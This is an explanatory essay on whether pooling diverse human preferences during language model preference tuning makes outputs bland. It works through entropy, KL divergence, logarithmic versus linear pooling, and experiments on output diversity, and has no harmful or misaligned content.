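# Does combining diverse preferences make language models bland?

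## Policies, preferences and three meanings of bland

A large language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of the preceding text. After the first round of training, developers adjust those probabilities, partly to fit people's judgements about which of two responses is better. People disagree about this, so the adjustment has to combine conflicting judgements into one model. A common complaint is that the resulting model is bland, which can mean at least three different things.

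Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality. The options are (A) to increase the minimum wage, (B) to expand access to education and job training, (C) to implement universal basic income, or (D) to lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. They imagine a survey in which 55% of people choose A, 20% B, 15% C and 10% D. How should a language model respond to the question?

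### A policy and its spread

Strictly speaking, the model has a probability for every possible response to that question, not a single response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to model training, defines a policy as a rule that assigns to each prompt a distribution over responses. The probability of response y given prompt x is usually written π(y | x). Sampling from the policy means drawing one response at random with those probabilities. The model does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

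A user normally sees one response sampled from the policy. If the policy matched the survey, about 55 users in every 100 would get answer A and 10 would get D. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model "distributionally pluralistic" when it is as likely to give each response as some chosen population is. Slocum and colleagues contrast this with a policy that gives A 99% of the time. A is the most likely answer under both policies, and someone who asked only once could easily miss the difference.

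Entropy measures the difference in spread. Take each answer's probability, multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability, and add up the results. With the 99% policy's last 1% shared equally among B, C and D, the two sums are:

- Survey split: 0.474 + 0.464 + 0.411 + 0.332 = 1.68 bits
- 99% on A: 0.014 + 0.027 + 0.027 + 0.027 = 0.10 bits

Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain answer has 0. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, which is 3.2 for the survey split and 1.07 for the 99% policy.

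Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution π lies from another, ρ. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable π makes the response than ρ does:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. It is 0.79 bits from the 99% policy to the survey split, and 2.03 bits in the other direction because answers that are common in the survey split are very rare under the 99% policy.

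### From text prediction to preference tuning

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. All later training is called post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the usual method with OpenAI's InstructGPT, built on the base model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers, for about 13,000 prompts, taught the model to respond to instructions. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any response a single score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to shift the policy towards responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning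 from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences they used were mostly those of their contractors and researchers.

The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response y has a hidden score r(y), and that the probability of y beating y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

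Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A and B are the only responses and 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. If the annotators split evenly, the gap is zero. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the fit.

We can't calculate that gap for A and B from the survey split, because we don't know which of the two the quarter of the population that chose C or D would prefer. The share preferring A to B could be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and the gap anywhere from 0.20 to 1.39. A comparison also records only which response won, so an annotator with a faint preference for A counts as much as one who finds B appalling.

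Halpern and colleagues object to the usual reading of the method, which treats differences between annotators as noise around a shared truth. They argue that where people really do disagree, fitting one score aggregates their preferences using a voting rule that nobody openly chose.

Reinforcement learning against the score comes with a restraint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, in which π_ref is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

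$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also helps to preserve variety. When the penalty's weight, β, is small, departures from the starting model are penalized only lightly, so the reward model's score dominates. (Some authors, including Halpern and colleagues, use β for the inverse of this weight.) KL divergence equals cross-entropy, which here measures how improbable the new policy's responses are under the starting model, minus the new policy's entropy. As Slocum and colleagues point out, β therefore sets both the pull towards the starting model and the bonus for varied responses.

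Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. At the objective's exact optimum, a response's score equals β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so that term cancels, and Rafailov and colleagues could put the log-ratio directly into the comparison formula. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the current log-ratios rank in the wrong order.

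Post-training now often includes data that no crowd of people judged. For Olmo 3, a family of models with openly released weights and training data, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 DPO pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every "chosen" response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every "rejected" one. The next step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule that checks the output. If a model loses variety at one of these steps, disagreement among human annotators is not an obvious cause.

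### Three claims in one word

*The Vibe-Automation of Automation* (2026), a paper on computer science education, makes a typical version of the complaint. It claims that systems tuned by RLHF converge on competent but undistinctive work, and compares this to mode collapse (the concentration of outputs on a few of the many acceptable ones) and to beige, "the color that emerges when all colors are averaged". Having a narrow range, being average and lacking character are separate properties, and a policy can have any one without the others.

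One meaning of bland is sameness, which means that repeated samples resemble one another. Suppose a policy answers D, lower taxes on the wealthy, 99 times in 100, without a caveat. Its entropy is close to zero. But it is bland only in this sense, because just a tenth of the imagined population chose D, D sits at one end of the usual left–right scale, and many readers would object to it.

To measure sameness, researchers sample the same prompt many times and compare the results. Entropy over exact wordings is not very useful, because it counts two paraphrases as different answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, ask for stories, have a second model label each one by genre, location, main character's name and five other attributes, and compute the entropy of the labels. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity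 collapse in post-training?*, draw 16 responses per prompt and apply four measures. The first counts distinct word sequences. The second averages the distance between the responses' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The third uses a classifier to check whether responses contradict one another. The fourth, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different responses, from 1 if all are identical to 16 if none overlap. On tasks with checkable answers, they also measure variety among the correct responses alone, because a model that stops making a variety of mistakes will look less diverse even if it has lost nothing of value.

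All of these compare one response with another, so they don't measure variety within one. Sorensen and colleagues call a response "Overton-pluralistic" if it sets out every reasonable answer to the question. A model that gave the same survey of A, B, C and D every time would have zero entropy but still show every user all four views.

Centrality means that the answer takes a middle position. A policy might recommend a modest rise in the minimum wage in one sample, a slightly larger tax credit for low-paid workers in the next, and a small training levy on employers in the third, each time without hedging. The samples differ, and each commits to something that somebody will dislike, but all of them lie between the poles of the debate. Centrality also differs from popularity. Answer A has a majority in the survey, so a policy that collapses onto A has moved to the majority's answer, wherever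 that lies on the scale.

Measuring centrality requires a scale, and averages on a scale can mislead. A policy that gives A half the time and D half the time might average out at the centre of a left–right axis without ever producing a centrist answer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four levels of agreement, by examining individual answers as well as the final coordinate. "Extremeness" is the share of propositions on which the model's most probable answer is one of the two outer options, and "directional agreement" is the share on which that answer points in a given political direction. Random answering gives 0.50 on both measures and a coordinate at the origin, so a model that cannot follow the questions may appear moderate.

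Studies of this type also have to choose whose centre to use. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, observe that these studies give no argument for treating either the test's zero point or the distribution of public opinion as neutral. Instead of comparing averages, Sorensen and colleagues would compare the model's whole distribution of answers with that of a named population, using KL divergence or a similar measure. Free text must first be sorted into categories, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) describes sampling open-ended interview replies and having another model assign each to a survey category. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) separates a model's behaviour distribution, the probabilities with which it would answer, from its knowledge distribution, the split it reports when asked about a group. Asking for percentages is therefore no substitute for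 sampling answers, because a model could correctly report a split of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent and still answer A every time.

The remaining claim is that the answer avoids commitment and offence. Suppose one sample asks the user for their own view, another gives a history of inequality statistics, and a third politely refuses to answer. These responses have no position on the scale, central or otherwise, and are alike only in that they recommend nothing.

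Hedging is fairly easy to grade. The scale in *Clash of Languages* (2026) runs from 1, a direct argument with no caveats, to 5, hedging that makes a clear position hard to find. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposite political sides, and records how often responses acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts refusing a political request without a valid justification as a form of bias.

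Offence has to be measured separately because it depends on the reader. Stray and colleagues asked people for their position on an issue, then had them rate their approval of a response on a five-point scale. A response is inoffensive if people on both sides approve of it. A firm, uncaveated case for job training might pass this test, and a refusal may fail it even if it has no political slant. Halpern and colleagues use "bland" in roughly this sense, for responses that a broad range of people find moderately acceptable, as opposed to distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

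A developer can also deliberately train a model to be reticent. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models to answer so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. When such a model declines to take sides, that training may be enough to explain it, without any averaging of preferences.

### Where the combining happens

Developers usually combine preferences in the training data, before optimizing a policy. They put all the annotators' comparisons into one dataset and tune one model on it, through a reward model or by DPO. By the time optimization starts, disagreement among annotators affects only the size of the gaps between scores.

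The alternative is to tune several models separately, perhaps one for accuracy and one for brevity, and combine their probabilities while generating text. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method, which picks each token from a weighted combination of the models' predictions. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) targets a weighted geometric average of the models' probabilities for complete responses. Both approaches are attractive because the developer can change the weights without retraining.

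Kurennoy and colleagues show that the weighted product of several specialist models is exactly the policy that tuning one model on the weighted sum of their rewards would produce. This requires each specialist to be the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same starting model and the same β. Tuning one model on pooled comparisons can give a different result. Suppose two groups of equal size compare A with B, and 90% of one group prefer A while the other group is evenly split. If their comparisons are pooled, 70% favour A, which gives a score gap of 0.85. If a separate reward is fitted to each group, the gaps are 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. At the same β, the merged model therefore leans further towards A than the model tuned on the pooled data, although the people and their opinions are the same.

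## What multiplying distributions does to their spread and centre

The weighted product in that last comparison is one of several ways to combine distributions, and the same members can produce very different results under different rules. Suppose n members (models, groups or people) each have a distribution over the same responses, written P₁ to Pₙ, and member i has a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to one. The linear pool is the weighted average of the members' probabilities:

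$$P_{\mathrm{lin}}(y) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(y)$$

Sampling from it is the same as picking a member at random, with those weights, and letting it answer. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$P_{\mathrm{log}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(y)^{w_i}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \prod_i P_i(y')^{w_i}$$

The name comes from the fact that its logarithm is a weighted average of the members' log-probabilities, up to a constant. The raw product, or product of experts, gives every member an exponent of one:

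$$P_{\mathrm{prod}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z'}\prod_i P_i(y)$$

Writers sometimes treat the logarithmic pool and the raw product as the same. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, equates averaging in log space with both Genest and Zidek's logarithmic pooling (1986) and Hinton's product of experts (1999). The difference matters for variety because, for n distributions with equal weights, the raw product is the logarithmic pool raised to the power n and rescaled.

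*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear and logarithmic pools as minimizing the average KL divergence between the pool and its members, but in opposite directions. The linear pool minimizes the average of KL(Pᵢ ‖ P), which is large when the pool gives little probability to something a member often produces, so it covers everything that any member is likely to say. The logarithmic pool minimizes the average of KL(P ‖ Pᵢ), which is large when the pool often produces something a member almost never would, so it avoids anything that some member is very unlikely to say.

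### Overlap and sharpening

Take two members who have opposite favourites, A and B, but give the same probability to a compromise, C.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 60% | 1% | 39% | 1.04 bits |
| Second member | 1% | 60% | 39% | 1.04 bits |
| Linear pool | 30.5% | 30.5% | 39% | 1.57 bits |
| Logarithmic pool | 14.2% | 14.2% | 71.6% | 1.15 bits |
| Raw product | 3.7% | 3.7% | 92.7% | 0.45 bits |

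For the logarithmic pool, A and B each get √(0.60 × 0.01) = 0.077, and C gets √(0.39 × 0.39) = 0.39. These add up to 0.545, so C's share is about 72%. Without the square roots, the three numbers are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.152, and C's share is 93%.

Two effects raise C from 39% to 93%. The first is overlap, which means an answer keeps its probability only if no member nearly rules it out. A and B each get 1% from some member, and that alone raises C to 72%. The second is sharpening, which happens when the exponents add up to more than one. C is five times as probable as A in the logarithmic pool, and the raw product squares that ratio to 25.

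The raw product sharpens a distribution even when the members agree. If both members had the first member's distribution, the logarithmic pool would return it unchanged, but the raw product would raise A from 60% to 70%. With ten identical members, the raw product gives A 98.7%. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine probabilities, note that among pools of this multiplicative type, only those whose weights sum to one always preserve a distribution that all the members share. A product of many similar models can therefore lose most of its variety.

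Sharpening doesn't inherently favour compromises either. Suppose the members dislike each other's favourites less, with distributions (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.60, 0.20). C has 20% in the linear pool and 22% in the logarithmic pool, but only 14% in the raw product. In the logarithmic pool with equal weights, C beats A only if the probability both members give C is above the geometric mean of the probabilities they give A. That mean is now 0.35, up from 0.077 before. Multiplication helps the compromise when each member nearly rules out the other's favourite. Otherwise it may do little or even hurt.

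For forecasts, there is a good argument for letting one member's near-zero probability count so heavily. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) imagine two experts who assign probabilities of (0.04%, 49.98%, 49.98%) and (49.98%, 0.04%, 49.98%) to three outcomes. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6%. If both experts are calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time, then one has found strong evidence against the first outcome and the other has found strong evidence against the second, so the third should get almost all the probability. Similarly, the logarithmic pool of a 0.1% forecast and a 50% forecast is about 3%, because the 50% forecaster may have no evidence. The linear pool gives 25%.

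The argument doesn't carry over directly to preferences, because someone who would almost never choose A has not discovered that A is false. Whether their aversion should count for more than someone else's enthusiasm is a question of fairness, not calibration.

Overlap also depends on how finely the options are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example with two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" leaves the chance of no rain at 50%. Pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain pushes it slightly above 50%, because the forecasters' disagreement about the type of rain shrinks both rainy options.

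This can matter a great deal for text, because one position can be worded in many ways. If the first member in the table above phrases C one way 38% of the time and another way 1% of the time, and the second member does the reverse, both still give C 39% in total. But the logarithmic pool over exact wordings now gives C 44% instead of 72%. So when two models agree on a compromise but word it differently, multiplying their distributions can give it much less probability than if they worded it the same way. The linear pool gives C 39% however finely we divide the wordings.

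### Two opposed bell curves

On a continuous scale, multiplication can move the answer to a place that neither member favours. Let one member's answers follow a bell curve centred at −3 on some left–right scale, and the other's a bell curve centred at +3, both with a variance of 1. Multiplying the square roots of the two curves, and leaving out constants that do not depend on x, gives

$$e^{-(x+3)^2/4}\; e^{-(x-3)^2/4} = e^{-4.5}\; e^{-x^2/2}$$

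After rescaling, the product is a single bell curve centred at 0, again with a variance of 1. The raw product has the same centre, but its variance is only one half. About 68% of the rescaled product's answers lie within one unit of 0, compared with only 2.3% of each member's. The linear pool's answers also average 0, but it still has two peaks, and just 2.3% of its answers lie within that range.

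The logarithmic pool is therefore as varied as either member but entirely centrist. A test for sameness would miss the shift to the centre, which a test for centrality would detect. The factor e^−4.5, about 0.011, is Z, which measures how much the two members overlap. Rescaling removes this factor, so if the members stood at −30 and +30 instead, the pool would be the same curve centred at 0 and would not reflect the wider disagreement.

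Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* describes a parallel case where the middle is the right answer. Two people start out treating every bias of a coin as equally likely. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The linear pool of their opinions has two peaks. The logarithmic pool has one peak at a half, and is what somebody would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The full evidence is 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the logarithmic pool has the right centre but is too wide. From this starting point, the raw product of the two opinions is exactly what somebody would believe after seeing all 200 tosses. Sharpening is correct here because the two sets of tosses are separate evidence about one coin.

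The coin has a single bias, and both samples are noisy measurements of it. If one person wants a top tax rate of 30% and another wants 70%, treating 50% as the best estimate assumes that their disagreement is noise too. Halpern and colleagues reject that assumption for annotators.

The single central peak also depends on the shape of the curves. A bell curve's log-probability falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so each further step away lowers it more than the one before, and the sum of the two curves' log-probabilities is highest at the midpoint. If the log-probability falls in proportion to distance (a Laplace distribution), the sum is the same everywhere between the two centres, and the logarithmic pool is flat from −3 to +3. With the much fatter tails of a Cauchy distribution, the pool has two peaks, near −2.8 and +2.8, and a dip at zero. We can't tell whether a product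 of two opposed models would be centrist without knowing how fast each model's probabilities fall as answers move away from its own position.

### Entropy can rise

Multiplying distributions can make the result less concentrated than its members. Suppose one member gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. In their logarithmic pool, A and B have 47.6% each, and C has 4.8%. The pool's entropy is 1.23 bits, compared with 0.16 for each member and 1.07 for the linear pool. The raw product, at 1.04 bits, is also more spread out than either member.

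C gains little because each member gives C only the same 1% that it gives the other member's favourite. A and B each have one strong supporter, so they stay well ahead. Most of the logarithmic pool's entropy comes from the near-tie between A and B, which the linear pool also has. The logarithmic pool's entropy is higher because it also raises C from 1% to almost 5%.

In the earlier table, too, the logarithmic pool has slightly more entropy than either member (1.15 bits against 1.04) but much less than the linear pool. Whether combining preferences narrows the range of answers therefore depends on what the result is compared with. A merged model could be more varied than each model that went into it and still be far less varied than the population those models represent.

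The entropy of a logarithmic pool splits into two parts. In the notation above, a formula in de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2018), *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, becomes

$$H(P_{\mathrm{log}}) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\mathrm{log}}}[-\log P_i(y)] \;-\; \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

The first part is how improbable the pool's answers are, on average, under the members' own distributions. The second is subtracted from the first and grows as the members overlap less. For the two nearly certain members, the parts are 3.50 and 2.27 bits, which leaves an entropy of 1.23 bits. Greater disagreement raises both parts, so it can raise or lower the entropy.

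De Carvalho and colleagues also tried choosing weights to maximise the pool's entropy. In their example, which combines four experts' opinions about a survival probability, this gave all the weight to one expert. A developer who chose weights only to preserve variety could end up not combining preferences at all.

### When every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when all the members of a pool are better off than they would be alone. They have in mind a single neural network made up of "subagents", each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes, but the mathematics applies to any group of distributions. They define member i's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that the member gave it, known as the log score. A member's gain from joining is its average welfare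 under the pool minus its average welfare under its own distribution. They show that

$$\text{gain}_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i)$$

where H is entropy and P is the pool. A member gains if the pool is more concentrated than the member is, by enough to outweigh the distance between them.

With only two outcomes and two members that differ, no choice of weights can make one member better off without making the other worse off. The pool's probability for either outcome, say A, lies between the two members' probabilities. Pooling therefore raises A's probability for the member that gave it the lower one and lowers it for the other. The first member gains only if A is already its favourite, and the second gains only if A is not its favourite. Both can't be true, because the second member gave A the higher probability.

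With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member of some groups, but for other groups no choice of positive weights does. A linear pool never benefits every member. Lee and colleagues explain that it amounts to picking a member at random to decide, and that member's preferences may be opposed to everyone else's.

KL divergence is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool has lower entropy than that member, and all the members can gain only if the pool has lower entropy than each of them. This is an inference from the identity, not one of the theorems just described, but it also helps explain why linear pooling fails. The entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies, so a linear pool can't have lower entropy than every member.

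For example, two members with distributions (0.200, 0.001, 0.799) and (0.001, 0.200, 0.799) both gain from their logarithmic pool, which is about (0.017, 0.017, 0.966). Entropy falls from 0.73 bits for each member to 0.25 for the pool. Subtracting the KL divergence from the pool to each member, 0.27 bits, leaves each with a gain of 0.21 bits. Under the linear pool, both would lose 0.76 bits. Both members already favoured C, and the logarithmic pool removes most of the 20% that each gave to an answer the other almost never chooses.

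By contrast, both members in the earlier table lose 0.98 bits by this measure, even though each gave the compromise, C, 39% and the logarithmic pool gives it 72%. They lose because each still prefers its own favourite to C and the pool produces the other's favourite 14% of the time.

How much we can conclude from this about anyone's welfare depends on the log score. Lee and colleagues choose it because language models are trained to maximize this quantity, the log-probability of text. It also fits their pooling rule, because taking a weighted sum of the members' log scores and converting it back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool.

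As a measure of what people want, though, the average log score has an odd bias towards repetition, because a distribution's score is highest when its most probable answer comes up every time. If we treat the imagined survey on inequality as one member and replace it with a policy that always recommends the minimum wage, the majority's choice, the member "gains" 0.82 bits, although the 45% of people who chose something else lose all their representation. The link between universal gain and lower entropy is therefore partly a result of using this measure.

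Probability is also a poor guide to how much a model's developers or annotators liked a response. Long responses have low probabilities simply because they contain many tokens. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, in a preference-tuned model, the score implied by training depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the starting model, not on the probability alone. A stock phrase may be probable because it was common in the original training text. Lee and colleagues present their analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such subagents in any particular model.

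### Combining finished models

Multiplying two models' probabilities for every possible response isn't feasible. The usual shortcut is to combine them token by token. At each step, the program takes each model's log-probability for every possible next token, multiplies it by the model's weight and adds up the results. It then rescales these into probabilities and samples one token. If y<t stands for the tokens before position t, the probability of a whole response under this procedure is

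$$\prod_t \frac{\prod_i P_i(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{w_i}}{Z(y_{<t})} = \frac{\prod_i P_i(y)^{w_i}}{\prod_t Z(y_{<t})}$$

The numerator on the right is the same as in a logarithmic pool of whole responses. That pool would divide by the same constant for every response, but here the denominator depends on the tokens in the response. Z is close to one where the models agree about the next token and small where they disagree. Dividing by a small Z raises the probability of responses that include points of disagreement, which partly cancels the penalty for being unlikely under one of the models.

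Suppose two models both begin an answer about inequality with "Raise" 80% of the time and "Train" 20% of the time. After "Raise", one model continues with "wages" 99% of the time and "thresholds" 1% of the time, and the other does the reverse. After "Train", both always continue with "workers". The logarithmic pool over whole responses gives "Train workers" 56%, because each of the other two answers has a probability of less than 1% under one of the models. Token-by-token pooling gives it only 20%, because the first word is chosen before the models' disagreement about what follows "Raise" has any effect.

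Chan and colleagues found an example of this with GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. To find physicists who were also authors, they multiplied the model's probabilities for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They scored 200 completions in two ways, by multiplying the probabilities of whole completions and by multiplying token by token. Compared with the whole-completion method, the token-by-token method gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Vague openings such as "a" or "my" are reasonably likely after either prompt, so they score well at the first step even if the finished sentence fits poorly. As a check, the researchers asked the model directly for a favourite "physicist and author". Its probabilities for that prompt had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-completion scores and just 0.09 with the token-by-token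 scores.

In this way, a combined model can become vague even if nobody prefers vague answers. In the "Raise" example, however, token-by-token pooling gave the shared answer too little weight, so this shortcut does not consistently push towards compromise or away from it.

Chan and colleagues get closer to the whole-response pool by building several partial responses in parallel, reweighting them as they grow, and periodically replacing the less promising ones with copies of the better ones. This usually beat the best single model on tasks such as school mathematics and writing database queries, but not on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Multiplicative pools also did better than averaging. A linear pool's expected accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, so it cannot exceed the best member's, while a product can do better by concentrating on answers to which all its members give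 substantial probability. This is a strong reason to multiply when a question has a right answer, but the experiments measured accuracy and don't show how multiplying affects variety when many answers are acceptable.

### What happened to variety in experiments

Most of the experiments that did measure variety combine a tuned model with its own base model to try to recover some of the variety that tuning removed. Judging by the formulas, this should work. For example, the policy that answers A 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.10 bits, and the survey split has 1.68 bits. Pooling them logarithmically gives 0.54 bits, compared with 1.13 bits for a linear pool.

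Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested almost exactly this kind of pool. At each step they gave equal weight to the log-probabilities of a tuned model and its base model, but allowed only tokens in the top 95% of the tuned model's probability. The base model could therefore change the relative probabilities of the tuned model's likely tokens but not add new ones. They generated 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts, with five pairs of models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The stories for a given prompt became more varied in wording and meaning for every pair except Llama 3.1 8B, whose wording became less varied. The gains were modest, and the stories stayed about as realistic by an automatic measure. Each story, pooled or not, began with a different 20-token opening from a human writer, so some of the variety came from the openings.

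*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses either the base model or the tuned model to supply each token, rather than multiplying their probabilities. For example, it can use the base model where that model's next-token probabilities are spread out. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, human judges found the results more diverse than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons. The study also tried two simpler combinations, one taking half the responses from each model (a linear pool) and the other merging the models' next-token distributions. Across all the tests, the better of these two supplied 1.5% of the best available trade-offs between diversity and quality, against 32.7% for switching. These figures compare the methods with each other, so the simpler combinations could still have been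 more varied than the tuned model alone.

Wang and colleagues also switched between two tuned models, which is closer to merging specialists. This pair scored only 0.014 on a measure of how much of the range of diversity and quality a method can reach. A single tuned model sampled at different temperatures scored 0.200, and a tuned model paired with its base scored 0.474. But the two tuned models were general-purpose assistants from the same developer and had not been tuned to the preferences of groups who disagree.

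Combining whole answers from different developers' models does seem to increase variety. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) asked six older models to name three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting, and repeated each question ten times. For the historical figures, the entropy of a single model's answers averaged 2.1 bits, compared with 3.0 for the six models' combined answers and 4.6 for answers from ten people on X. Entropy also rose for television series, from 2.6 to 3.2 bits. For cities, the reported entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.8 bits, but the 2.9 can't be right, because each model named only 5.2 different cities on average, which allows at most about 2.4 bits. The combined sample was six times as large as each model's, which gave rare answers more chances to appear.

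Other researchers merge the models' parameters instead of their probabilities. The two methods are equivalent only in special cases. For example, if the models differ only in their final layer, averaging their weights also averages the scores they convert into probabilities. In general, a merged network need not resemble either kind of pool.

In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) stacked the lower layers of a tuned model under the upper layers of its base model, without averaging anything. They tested every possible split point for LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5, with ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in four tasks. At almost every split, the merged model's outputs were more varied in meaning than the tuned model's. The quality results are harder to interpret, because they gave all the models plain text without the chat format that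 tuned models are designed for, and the tuned Qwen model did worse than its base model.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of versions of a model saved during fine-tuning. It measures how varied the answers, meanings and operations are in the model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. As supervised fine-tuning goes on, this chance can fall for large k even while single attempts improve, because the model keeps repeating the same failed approach. Averaging the weights improved both the typical success rate and its consistency across problems, whereas changing the sampling temperature improved one but worsened the other. The test covers only problems with checkable answers, and the averaged versions all come from training one model for one purpose.

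The method in *Rewarded soups* (2023) is the closest to combining people's preferences. It starts several models from the same point, tunes each on a different reward and then averages their weights. It is meant to let a developer choose among trade-offs between the rewards after training, which is a different kind of variety from the range of answers that one merged model gives to one prompt. The diversity experiments described here show that adding a more varied model can make a narrow one less repetitive. None of them merged models tuned to the preferences of people who disagree, so they do not test whether combining opposed preferences makes answers more alike or moves them towards the middle.

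## How preference tuning magnifies a majority

Developers rarely multiply finished models. They usually tune one policy on everyone's pooled comparisons, but this also results in a product of distributions. The weight on the KL penalty, β, determines how sharp that product is.

### The tuned policy as a product

Tuning maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, π_ref. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, treat each response's probability as a separate variable, and add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

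$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every response, solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The tuned policy is the starting policy multiplied by an exponential "tilt" towards high rewards. Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers on language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists already had.

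Now suppose each person i has their own reward rᵢ, and the developer tunes on a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights wᵢ that add up to one. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the people's tilts multiply:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\prod_i q_i(y)^{\,w_i/\beta}, \qquad q_i(y) \propto e^{r_i(y)}$$

Here qᵢ is person i's preferences written as a distribution, and the exponents add up to 1/β. If the starting model favours no response, a β of 1 gives the logarithmic pool of everyone's preferences, and a β of 0.1 gives that pool raised to the tenth power. The second result is as sharp as a raw product of ten equally weighted members, however many people there are.

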